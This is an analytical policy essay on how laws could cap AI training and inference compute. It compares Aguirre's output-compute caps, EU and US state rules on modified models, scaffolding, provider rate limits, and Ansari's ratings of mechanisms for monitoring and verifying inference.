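Generating a single stream of 100 tokens per second takes 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1% of an H100's capacity, so one person waiting for one answer would not come near the limit, no matter how hard the question is.

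Since real chips run below their rated speed, a rule must also specify which speed it counts. To estimate training compute from hardware, the Commission multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves, which is 50% in its examples. An operator achieving 50% could run 200,000 H100 chips before reaching a cap on the operations they perform. The proposed American rule used the theoretical maximum speed, without sparsity, and by that measure 100,000 chips would reach the cap. A regulator can check rated speed by counting chips, but a cap on rated speed also counts operations the chips never perform.

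### One service or millions of conversations

Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100 chips to answer ten million unrelated users. Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a model running steadily as the total speed of the cluster, which puts this company at the cap. But he defines it as the rate at which Output Compute changes over "a series of outputs", and answers to different users don't add to each other's Output Compute because they don't depend on each other. If each conversation is its own series, the rate is 10^13 FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of the cap.

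Aguirre limits the inference of an "AI system", which he describes in *How to not build AGI* as connected neural networks and other software. This wording favours the second reading, since the conversations are not connected. But his burden of proof makes it hard to treat them as separate. Chips usually process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change how numbers are rounded, which occasionally changes a word in an answer. A strict investigator could say that each user's request was physically able to affect the other users' answers. A workable rule would have to exempt such accidental links and count only links through which one answer passes information to another.

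Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in 2026. If that many agents all read from and wrote to the same folder, each output could depend on everything the others had done, so they would clearly be one system. At 100 tokens a second each, with 50 billion active weights, they would use 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the capacity of about 300 H100 chips and 0.3% of the rate cap. Agents also reread long texts at each step, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would still be far below the cap. At 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, their combined Output Compute would take about a century to reach 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the rate cap would take roughly ten million such agents.

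The cap therefore constrains only very large linked systems, and the hard part is finding the links. US regulators tried to identify these systems by their networking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the test in the executive order, which required companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. Aguirre's cap is set at the same computing speed, but the order required only reporting. The later proposed rule raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, and counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count as one cluster.

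This test suits training, where chips must exchange huge amounts of data, but agents exchange text, which needs very little bandwidth. At about four bytes each, a billion tokens a second comes to 32 gigabits a second, so all the text produced by a system running at Aguirre's cap could travel over a connection a third as fast as the executive order's threshold. Two data centres, each just below the cap, could share everything their agents wrote over such a connection and still count as separate clusters. Aguirre suggests that chips could carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. This would limit agents only if it also covered the ordinary network connections through which they share files.

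### Slow projects and stored answers

Some large projects would stay below both caps because they are slow. A system that works on one problem for six months with 1,000 H100 chips uses about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This inference alone exceeds the European threshold for training, but its rate is 1% of Aguirre's cap. If the model took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Output Compute is 2.6 × 10^25, under 3% of the 10^27 limit. To reach that limit within a year, the system would need about 32,000 chips running continuously.

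People could also restart the count. If a manager substantially rewrites the system's plan every month, the graph stops there and the total for the inputs starts again. Even at the maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP/s, a month adds only 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the total would never reach the cap. Aguirre may want this, since *Keep the Future Human* favours AI in which people are closely involved, including composite systems that combine several weaker parts under human supervision. Such a system would accumulate Output Compute only between human interventions. But he does not define a significant change, so companies could pay people to make trivial edits to restart the count.

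The rate has a similar weakness because it depends on the time between outputs. A cluster could compute at 10^21 FLOP/s for one second, hold back the result for nine more, and report an average of 10^20 FLOP/s. A rule could prevent this by capping the hardware's speed at every moment or by fixing the averaging period.

Stored results cause the opposite problem, a low rate with a high total. Suppose a company spends 10^24 FLOP searching for a proof and then sends it to anyone who asks. Each delivery takes almost no computation, but its Output Compute still includes the whole search. That seems right, since storing the proof doesn't make it easier to find. But the company must then record how much computation went into every file its AI systems might reuse.

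Caching also affects ordinary agents, because a model can store its processed version of a long text and reuse it at the next step. An agent that reads the same 100,000 tokens at each of 100 steps would use 10^18 FLOP if it processed them each time, but about 10^16 if it processed them once. A regulator that capped tokens read would record the same amount in both cases, whereas under a cap on FLOP, a company that used caching could do a hundred times as much of this work.

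### Short numbers and faster chips

Aguirre says that 10^18 FLOP/s is very roughly 1,000 H100 chips or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. This implies that one B200 equals ten H100s, but the ratio is much smaller when both chips use the same number format. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15, so the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast.

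The number format explains most of the gap. The B200's rated speed doubles each time the length of the numbers is halved, so in 4-bit arithmetic it reaches about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nine times the H100's 16-bit speed. The B200 has the same rating for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so Aguirre may have used either figure. Either way, his conversion compares the two chips on different terms. At these speeds, an operator could reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s with 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, about 44,000 B200s using 16-bit numbers, or about 11,000 B200s using 4-bit numbers.

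A rule must therefore specify how to count operations on shorter numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The proposed American rule also gave integer and floating-point operations the same weight, and Heim and Koessler recommend the word "operations" instead of "FLOP" so that a threshold does not depend on the type of arithmetic. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the American rule counted as two operations.

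Scher and colleagues weight a chip's speed by the length of its numbers when they define an H100-equivalent. Their measure, Total Processing Performance, is

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bits per number)

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a score of 15,824. A B200 scores about 36,000 in 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s whichever is used.

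A cap that counts all operations equally limits how many tokens an operator can produce, while a cap weighted by bits limits how many chips the operator can use. A token takes the same number of operations in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so an unweighted cap of 10^20 operations a second allows 10^9 tokens a second from the example model in either format, though an operator who uses shorter numbers needs fewer chips. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents weighted by bits, the operator can produce four times as many tokens with the same chips by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

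If a cap aims to limit what an AI system can do, it makes sense to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, since many models lose little quality when they run on numbers with fewer bits. Weighting operations by bits suits a cap that inspectors enforce by counting chips. A regulator could also choose weights in between. For example, if tests showed that a 4-bit operation did 60% as much useful work as a 16-bit one, it could count as 0.6 of a 16-bit operation. But that percentage would differ between models and change as developers got better at using low-precision numbers, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests.

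### Query, user, system or data centre

The wording of a cap also determines whose computation it adds together. The table gives possible limits for four choices, with a model of 50 billion active weights as the example. Only the limit on a linked system comes from Aguirre.

| The cap applies to | Example of a limit | Who else it would affect | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 50 million tokens | People with long but harmless tasks | Split the task into several queries |
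| One user | 10^20 FLOP a day, about what one H100 can do | Large firms and companies that resell AI services | Open more accounts |
| One linked system | 10^20 FLOP/s | Few others, if the definition of a link is good | Hide the links or divide the system between companies |
| One data centre | 100,000 H100 chips | Popular services with unrelated customers | Connect several data centres by ordinary lines |

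A cap on each query is the only one of the four that directly limits long reasoning. Commercial providers already count tokens for billing, so many of them could apply it. But a user could save the model's notes from one query and paste them into the next. The second request would count as new under a simple per-query limit, whereas Aguirre's definitions would also include the compute used to produce the notes.

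A cap on each user would catch that. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, proposes that these companies estimate how much compute each customer uses. It points out that a customer's total is an upper limit for any single task, so the provider can check a cap without knowing what the customer is doing. This limit is loose for a customer that runs many small jobs, and nearly useless for one that rents chips to serve a million users of its own. The cap also depends on knowing who the customers are. Casper and colleagues faced the same problem with developers, and addressed it by treating legally separate companies as one developer if they have a formal partnership. A regulator could do the same for users, but informal cooperation would remain hard to detect.

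A linked system is closest to what worries Aguirre, because a million agents that pool their results could do things that a million separate users could not. It is also the hardest of the four to observe from outside. A data centre is the easiest to observe, since inspectors can find the building and count the chips. Limiting the size of data centres would indirectly restrict the largest linked systems, along with every big commercial service.

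### Does the rule regulate the model or its use?

Ord objects to adding inference to the existing thresholds. Compute thresholds separate models that could be dangerous from models that cannot be, so they regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counts, the same model may be legal or illegal depending on how long somebody runs it. He calls this a different and more challenging kind of threshold.

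Laws already regulate how people use things they are free to own, as speed limits do for cars, and Ord does not claim that a similar rule for AI is impossible. But a rule on use requires more frequent checks than a rule on training, because an authority can assess a model's training compute once, while its use can change with every request. Those checks are manageable if the model runs only on its developer's servers. Nobody is in a position to count the compute when an open-weight model runs on a private computer.

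A better reply is that a cluster is also an object, with a location, a number of chips and a rated speed that exist before anyone runs a model on it. The American executive order already set one threshold for models and another for clusters. Under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the hardware one operator controls, inspectors would judge objects rather than uses, which would answer Ord on that point. But the limit would address only the fear of very many copies cooperating. It would not stop anyone from amplifying a small model with long reasoning on one chip. Ord's objection still holds there, because the only way to detect that gain is to look at what the user does.

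Ord suggests a possible fix that still focuses on the model. The main threshold would stay at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, would apply to models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. He admits that this adds complexity and blurs the line. The lower threshold would now cover most new models of any importance, since even a research institute with modest resources trains its models to reason at length. A developer could also release a model just above 10^24 FLOP without reasoning training, and someone else could add that training later with about a tenth as much compute. The model would then become subject to the lower threshold, and the regulator might not know who owned it.

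## How can a rule limit changes made to a model after training?

A model can keep changing after its developer releases it, often because other people modify it. A law that limits those changes has to specify how much change it allows and who is responsible for the changes. Lawmakers have four main options. They can count the compute used for every later change toward the model's training total, or set a separate, lower limit for later changes. They can set a stricter training limit for models that have learned to use long reasoning, as Ord suggests. Or they can ban research that produces better ways of improving models.

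### Adding later changes to the training total

A rule can limit the running total of compute used to train a model, so that nobody has to decide where pre-training ends. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer who pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has exceeded the limit, although neither stage would have done so alone. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP works this way.

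A cap on the total compute used to train and modify a model depends on good records. A firm that downloads an open-weight model may find no statement of how much compute has already been used on it, and then cannot tell how much more it is allowed to use.

A worse problem is that whether a change is allowed depends on how close the model already is to the limit. If the limit is 10^26, anyone may add 99 times the original compute to a model trained with 10^24, but a 1% adjustment to a model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 would break the limit. Neither result has much to do with risk, since a change that uses little compute can matter a great deal. Toolformer's fine-tuning, for example, took about 0.1% of its original training compute. And if a model was over the limit when the law began, nobody could legally retrain it, even to make it refuse dangerous requests.

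### A separate ceiling for later changes

MIRI's draft gives changes to older models their own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors only have to measure the current run and don't need the model's history. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a milder rule, treating a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a model fine-tuned with less than that would have been a "covered model derivative".

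The ceiling can be a fixed number or a share of the original training compute. At six operations per weight per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 10^11 weights on about 170 billion tokens, but a model with 10^12 weights on only 17 billion. A fixed ceiling is therefore stricter for large models. The European Commission chose a share for its rule on modifying models because it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally.

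One reason for a prohibition to cap the compute used to change a model at a fixed number, rather than at a share of the model's original training compute, is that a share allows the most compute for changing the largest models, which are usually the strongest. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of one third would let anyone use about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to change it, 17 times the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow.

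Developers can get around either kind of ceiling if it applies to each run separately. Ten firms could each add 9 × 10^22 FLOP to the same model in turn, using nine times MIRI's limit in total. To stop this, the regulator would have to add up the changes across every version of the model, which requires the records that a separate ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary. Changes that take little compute but have large effects also stay under any ceiling that allows ordinary fine-tuning.

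### A stricter limit for models that reason at length

After OpenAI released its deep research tool in early 2025, Ord proposed his limits of 10^26 FLOP in general and perhaps 10^24 for models trained to use long inference. He thought the tool might well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying technically below that threshold. His proposal is the only one of the four that responds directly to inference scaling.

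By Ord's exchange rate, the hundredfold gap between the two limits is wide enough only if people use no more than about 700 times the usual inference, but his own example uses 10,000 times. To keep a model below the 10^26 level with that much inference, the lower limit would have to be about 1.6 × 10^23, and it would need to fall again whenever developers learned to use larger inference budgets.

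It is also hard to say which models the lower limit covers. A regulator that looked for a particular training step, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, could miss models that learned the same behavior by imitating worked solutions or from AI-written reasoning in their pre-training text. The regulator could instead test whether a model's scores keep rising as its token budget grows, but McFadyen and colleagues' results showed that this depends on the task. The regulator would therefore have to choose tasks and run a capability test, which compute limits were meant to avoid.

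Repeated sampling needs no reasoning training at all, so Ord's lower limit would not cover an ordinary model that people amplify that way.

### Forbidding the research

The other three designs limit how much compute goes into a model, so none of them addresses a training method that gets more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement starts. A research ban like the one in their draft could keep people from discovering a loop of amplification and distillation that works for language models.

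Restricting research on post-training does little about methods already published, and new work would be hard to find because it can start with very small models. Some reinforcement learning experiments have used models with 50 million weights, and under MIRI's draft nobody needs permission for a run that size. Officials would also have to judge a project before its results exist. For example, a team looking for a way to teach a model medical terminology with less compute might find one that works for everything.

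### How existing law treats modified models

European law handles changes by the original developer differently from changes by anyone else. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pre-training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. The developer must track the model's total training compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP.

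Under the European Commission's test, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a "provider" with legal duties of its own if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one that does not. A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. According to the Commission's FAQ, firms will become providers this way only "in exceptional circumstances", and the rule leaves most developers free to build on existing models.

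The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. There is also a case for not regulating smaller firms at first. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues, who would try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating the firms that build on their models. But one third of the original compute is a very high threshold for detecting a change in capabilities, because fine-tuning that uses under 1% can bring large gains.

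The rule also allows models to grow without anyone taking on new duties. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total has passed 10^25, but the second firm added only 22%, so by the one-third indicator it is not a provider. If each new firm may treat the previous version as the original, nine firms that each add 30% would together multiply the compute more than tenfold. The Commission could still classify such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. The rule may also undercount reinforcement learning, because for models without systemic risk it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It is unclear whether that includes generating practice attempts, the largest part of Olmo 3 Think's post-training.

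California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definition. The 2026 bill that rewrote it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, counts the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

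The bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. If a firm adds 2 × 10^24 operations to another company's model that was trained with 9.9 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but the firm has done only 2% of the work. It is not obvious whether the first company's computing also counts as the firm's. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them.

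New York also tried to cover distillation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that, in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for distilling it cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Orca's fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost perhaps $1,400. So the clause would have covered a few very large distillations and missed the cheap ones.

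The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the clause, along with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The laws in both states now mainly impose duties to publish and report. A developer must issue a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. In New York, a large developer's own safety framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

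None of this wording has been tested much in practice. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 1047 never took effect. The Commission could not issue fines until 2 August 2026, and its guidelines predicted that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold. Neither the Commission's FAQ nor Cooley's review of the state laws mentions a company that took on duties by modifying someone else's model, though both were written before the Commission could issue fines.

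### One fine-tuned model under each rule

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another firm fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. It uses about a third as much compute as Olmo 3 Instruct's extra training, and 20 times as much as the Thomson Reuters team needed to change the political leanings of a much larger model.

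| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Running total with a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 | Legal. The total is 1.01 × 10^24, about 1% or 0.1% of the limit |
| Running total with a limit of 10^24 | Illegal, although the change added only 1% |
| Separate ceiling of 10^23 (MIRI's figure) | Legal. The run uses a tenth of the ceiling and is right at the point where approval starts |
| Ord's lower limit of 10^24 for reasoning models | On the boundary. The limit matters only if the model has learned to reason at length |
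| Research ban | Legal with permitted methods and illegal with forbidden ones, whatever the FLOP |
| European guidelines | The second firm is not a provider. It would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^23 |
| California and New York | No duties. The model is at about 1% of the threshold |

Small drafting choices could reverse some of these results. The Commission's draft of April 2025 used a fixed cut-off, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran gave as around 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The second firm would have been a provider under that draft, because its run used three times that much compute. Under the final version, it could use 33 times as much compute before the question of whether it is a provider came up. The result may also change if the second firm fine-tunes the model through the first company's online service and never holds the weights, because the Commission may then treat the first company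 as the one that modified the model.

Every row except Ord's limit and the research ban would be the same whether the firm trained the model to draft leases or to break into computer networks.

### Why scaffolding escapes all four

Suppose the second firm leaves the weights unchanged and writes an agent program around the model. If people write the program, they use no compute that counts under any of these rules. If an AI with 10^12 weights writes it, generating a million tokens of code takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the fine-tuning run in the example.

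Adding software that breaks a long job into short steps involves no training, so it does not raise the running total of training compute or trigger a ceiling on post-training. Ord's lower limit depends on how the model was trained, so it does not cover an ordinary model that uses such software. MIRI's research ban exempts methods that leave the weights unchanged. Lawmakers could remove that exemption, but the software for a basic agent is short and simple, and banning work on it would mean policing a large part of ordinary software development.

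Ansari argues that an agent's capability comes as much from its scaffolding as from the model, although elaborate scaffolding now adds little to some strong models.

A law can at least mention scaffolding explicitly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including access to tools or data and combination with other software. But under that definition, a shop that connects a chatbot to its stock list has modified the model, and the bill set a compute threshold for fine-tuning and not for other modifications. New York's act mentions other software to narrow the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

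Lawmakers who want to regulate scaffolding therefore need something other than a count of training compute. One option is to test what the whole system can do. The Commission already judges modifications by whether they significantly change a model's capabilities, and uses compute as the indicator. But a test covers only the scaffolding that existed when the testers ran it. Somebody may write better scaffolding a month later, and if the weights are public, the regulator may never hear of it.

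Another option is to limit a system's tools and autonomy. For example, a rule could forbid giving certain models an unsupervised terminal on the open internet or the power to start copies of themselves. This targets what scaffolding adds, but "unsupervised" is hard to define when one person approves a hundred actions an hour. The limits would also have to be enforced outside the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. A private computer may have no such platform.

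The remaining option is to cap inference. Scaffolding often uses a lot of compute, so a limit on how much one user or one linked system may use would restrict searches like the LATS agent's. The cap would not restrict scaffolding that saves compute, such as a calculator that replaces a page of the model's arithmetic, and it would work only where somebody can meter compute use.

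## Can providers limit the inference their customers buy?

Commercial AI providers already meter compute use, because they charge for it. They count the tokens in every request, know which account sent it, limit how many tokens the account may use and can cut the account off. A government could use these controls to cap inference, but only if it could trust the counts and tell which accounts belong to the same customer.

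### What providers already count and limit

Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of 22 May 2026. Vertex AI and Bedrock are cloud services that offer several companies' models. All four vendors report how many tokens each request used. Anthropic separates new input from input read from a cache, and reports how much of the output was internal reasoning. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, although it shows customers only a summary of the reasoning. This detail would let a regulator allow for caching when converting tokens into FLOP.

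The vendors also limit how fast each customer can use tokens. Per minute, Anthropic's first paid tier allows 50 requests and, on some models, 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Its fourth tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, with up to 10 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens. Customers move up by buying more credit. OpenAI has six tiers. The highest is open to customers who have paid $1,000 and allows up to $200,000 of use a month. A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error message and has to wait.

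Anthropic can slow down, suspend or end a customer's access if they break its usage policy. It does not publish the full criteria for these decisions or describe a way to appeal, though a legal cap would probably need both.

### Turning a rate limit into a legal cap

A regulator would start by converting tokens into FLOP. A model with 50 billion active weights uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. A customer who used Anthropic's whole fourth-tier allowance on such a model would need about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day. That rate is the rated speed of 18 H100 chips and less than a five-thousandth of Aguirre's rate cap. A regulator that capped each customer at one H100's daily output would therefore have to cut the fourth-tier allowance to about one-eighteenth of its current size. The cap would not affect a customer on the lowest limits, who could use only about 5 × 10^18 FLOP a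 day.

The cap would also need to cover total tokens, because a per-minute limit only slows a long task down. AISI gave its hacking agents 50 million tokens per attempt. If all of them were new input, a customer limited to 30,000 a minute would need about 28 hours, while a customer on the highest fourth-tier limit would need five minutes. OpenAI already limits tokens per day as well as per minute. Vendors also let customers choose how much reasoning a model does on each request, so a regulator could require them to remove the highest settings.

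Other changes would be mostly administrative. Anthropic sets separate limits for large batches of requests, agents that it hosts and a faster mode, and a cap would have to cover their combined use. The allowance could no longer grow with the customer's spending and, like a training cap, it would have to shrink as models improve.

An arrangement like this would fit the approach Caputo (2025) favors in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, in which regulators monitor inputs such as inference compute while keeping the burden on large companies instead of their users. But Caputo also expects more companies to reach the frontier if progress stops depending on pre-training, and the regulator would have to check each company's metering.

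### One customer with several accounts

Providers set limits per organisation, so a customer who controls two organisations gets twice the allowance. Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain circumstances. Even if every provider checked identities carefully, a customer could buy a full allowance from each, because providers have no shared record of customers' usage.

Banks faced a similar problem with money laundering. They have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, which Ansari takes as evidence that checks can work at a very large scale. But this system took about thirty years to build and depends on international bodies that let governments share information. Ansari rates identity checks as adequate against a user with few resources, partly effective against a better-resourced one, and inadequate against a state that poses as an ordinary customer.

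Linking accounts would also catch customers who have done nothing wrong, such as two departments of one university with separate accounts for unrelated work.

### Nobody outside the provider can check the counts

Customers see a token count on the bill but usually can't see the reasoning tokens, which often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, according to *CoIn* (2025). *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues for outside audits of both hidden tokens and hidden model calls.

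In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed ways to audit token counts and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all of them. In the worst case, the provider could bill for almost 16 times as many reasoning tokens as the model had generated. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 50%, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit cannot work if all its evidence comes from the company being audited.

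A cap would reverse the incentive that these studies examine. A provider that bills by the token gains by reporting too many, but it would gain by reporting too few once a customer reached a legal limit. Per-token billing gives some protection, since a provider that hid tokens from the regulator would normally lose the income from them. A flat fee gives no such protection. Billing also doesn't cover use by the provider's own staff, which matters a great deal if the worry is that AI companies will use their models to speed up AI research.

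A regulator has powers that customers lack. Providers hide a model's reasoning partly so that competitors can't train on it, and that reason doesn't apply to an inspector. An inspector could also compare the number of tokens reported with the number of chips the provider owns. This would reveal very large omissions but not small ones, because the work a chip does varies so much with the model and the number of simultaneous users.

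### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Rate limits and token counts are two of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's September 2026 study. Ansari began with 27 candidates, merged those that overlapped, and kept those with support in academic work and some evidence from vendors. Six of the mechanisms monitor inference, seven verify what the monitoring shows, and seven enforce a limit or other rule.

Ansari then rated how ready each mechanism is. In the table below, "in use" means that at least one large vendor already sells or operates the technology behind the mechanism, "near-term" means two to three years of further work, "research" means five to ten years, and "speculative" means that the idea exists only on paper. Ansari also rated the mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary. The table includes two of them, a user with few resources and a state that operates the AI system itself.

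| Kind | Mechanism | Readiness | Against a user with few resources | Against a state-level operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens per request | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Inferring the type of task from which parts of the model are active | Near-term | Partial | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Counting cached and reasoning tokens separately | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
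| Monitoring | Tracking which region served a request | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Identifying accounts and tracing requests | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Measuring energy and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Verification | Attestation from hardware enclaves | Near-term | Not applicable | Partial |
| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Research | Not applicable | Inadequate |
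| Verification | Hardware-backed certificates for each output | Research | Not applicable | Inadequate |
| Verification | Cryptographic signatures on reasoning and tool use | In use | Adequate | Partial |
| Verification | Reports of capability tests | In use | Not applicable | Inadequate |
| Verification | Logs of the sources a model retrieved | In use | Partial | Inadequate |
| Verification | Showing the model's reasoning | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
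| Enforcement | Licences and access control | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Filtering outputs | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Restricting inference to certain countries | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Rate limits | In use | Adequate | Partial |
| Enforcement | Permissions for agents' actions | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Isolating the tools an agent uses | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |
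| Enforcement | Suspending access | In use | Adequate | Inadequate |

Fifteen mechanisms are already in use in this sense, but Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state-level operator, because a state can run models on its own machines, where no outside company counts tokens or enforces quotas. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit, arguing that such an operator would still have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A state with enough data centres of its own wouldn't need one, so this rating looks generous.

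The mechanisms also do badly against private companies that want to cheat. Ansari rates all twenty mechanisms against dishonest operators at three levels of resources, and only 11 of the 60 ratings are adequate. Nine of those 11 apply only to operators with few resources. For a cap on inference, this result matters more than the one for users, because the provider would apply the cap.

Ansari also asks who could best use each mechanism. Rate limits are a main tool for national regulators and for cloud marketplaces, which see every request that passes through them, but only a supporting tool for international agreements and industry self-regulation. Cloud marketplaces have ten main tools, more than any of the others, and self-regulation has one, showing the model's reasoning.

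Ansari, the study's only author, assigned the ratings from vendors' own documents, mostly by searching them for keywords instead of reading them in full. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed on five, and the engineer was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with extra weight on large disagreements and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

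Nobody checked the ratings against adversaries, and some are hard to explain. For example, Ansari rates token counting as inadequate against a dishonest operator with few resources but as partly effective against one with more. The readiness ratings are easier to defend, but they record only whether a technology is available. "In use" for rate limits means that vendors can refuse requests when customers send too many. None of the four vendors uses rate limits to keep a model's abilities below a legal ceiling, so the study has no evidence about how well that would work.

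### Hardware enclaves

Two of the unfinished mechanisms could make it easier to trust the provider's counts. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from its owner. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that only the hardware holds. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to learn which program ran. If that program includes a token counter, the provider can't alter the counter without changing the fingerprint.

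NVIDIA already offers this protection on its H100 and B200 chips, and Google and Amazon sell enclaves as part of their cloud services. But as of May 2026, none of the four vendors let customers check that an enclave had handled their requests to a model. Ansari attributes the delay to the vendors' choices about what to sell, since the technology exists, and thinks a regulator could require vendors to offer this check within two or three years.

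Enclaves are fast, but as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, users have to trust both the chip's vendor and the way it has built the enclave. A flaw in the design would undermine every count that relied on it, and a government might refuse to trust chips from a rival country.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually in seconds or less, and be confident that the committed model produced the answer from the given input.

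Producing the proof takes the most computation. AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while the proofs use numbers between 31 and about 256 bits long. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, which can amount to far more data than the model itself and may not fit in a chip's memory.

Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a leading system, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 0.05 seconds on an H100 at its rated speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model.

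Proving a whole answer takes even longer, because the model runs once for every token it generates. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens from the 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days to prove, on top of 23 days to prepare the commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, which avoids much of the repetition, so the time needed today should be shorter.

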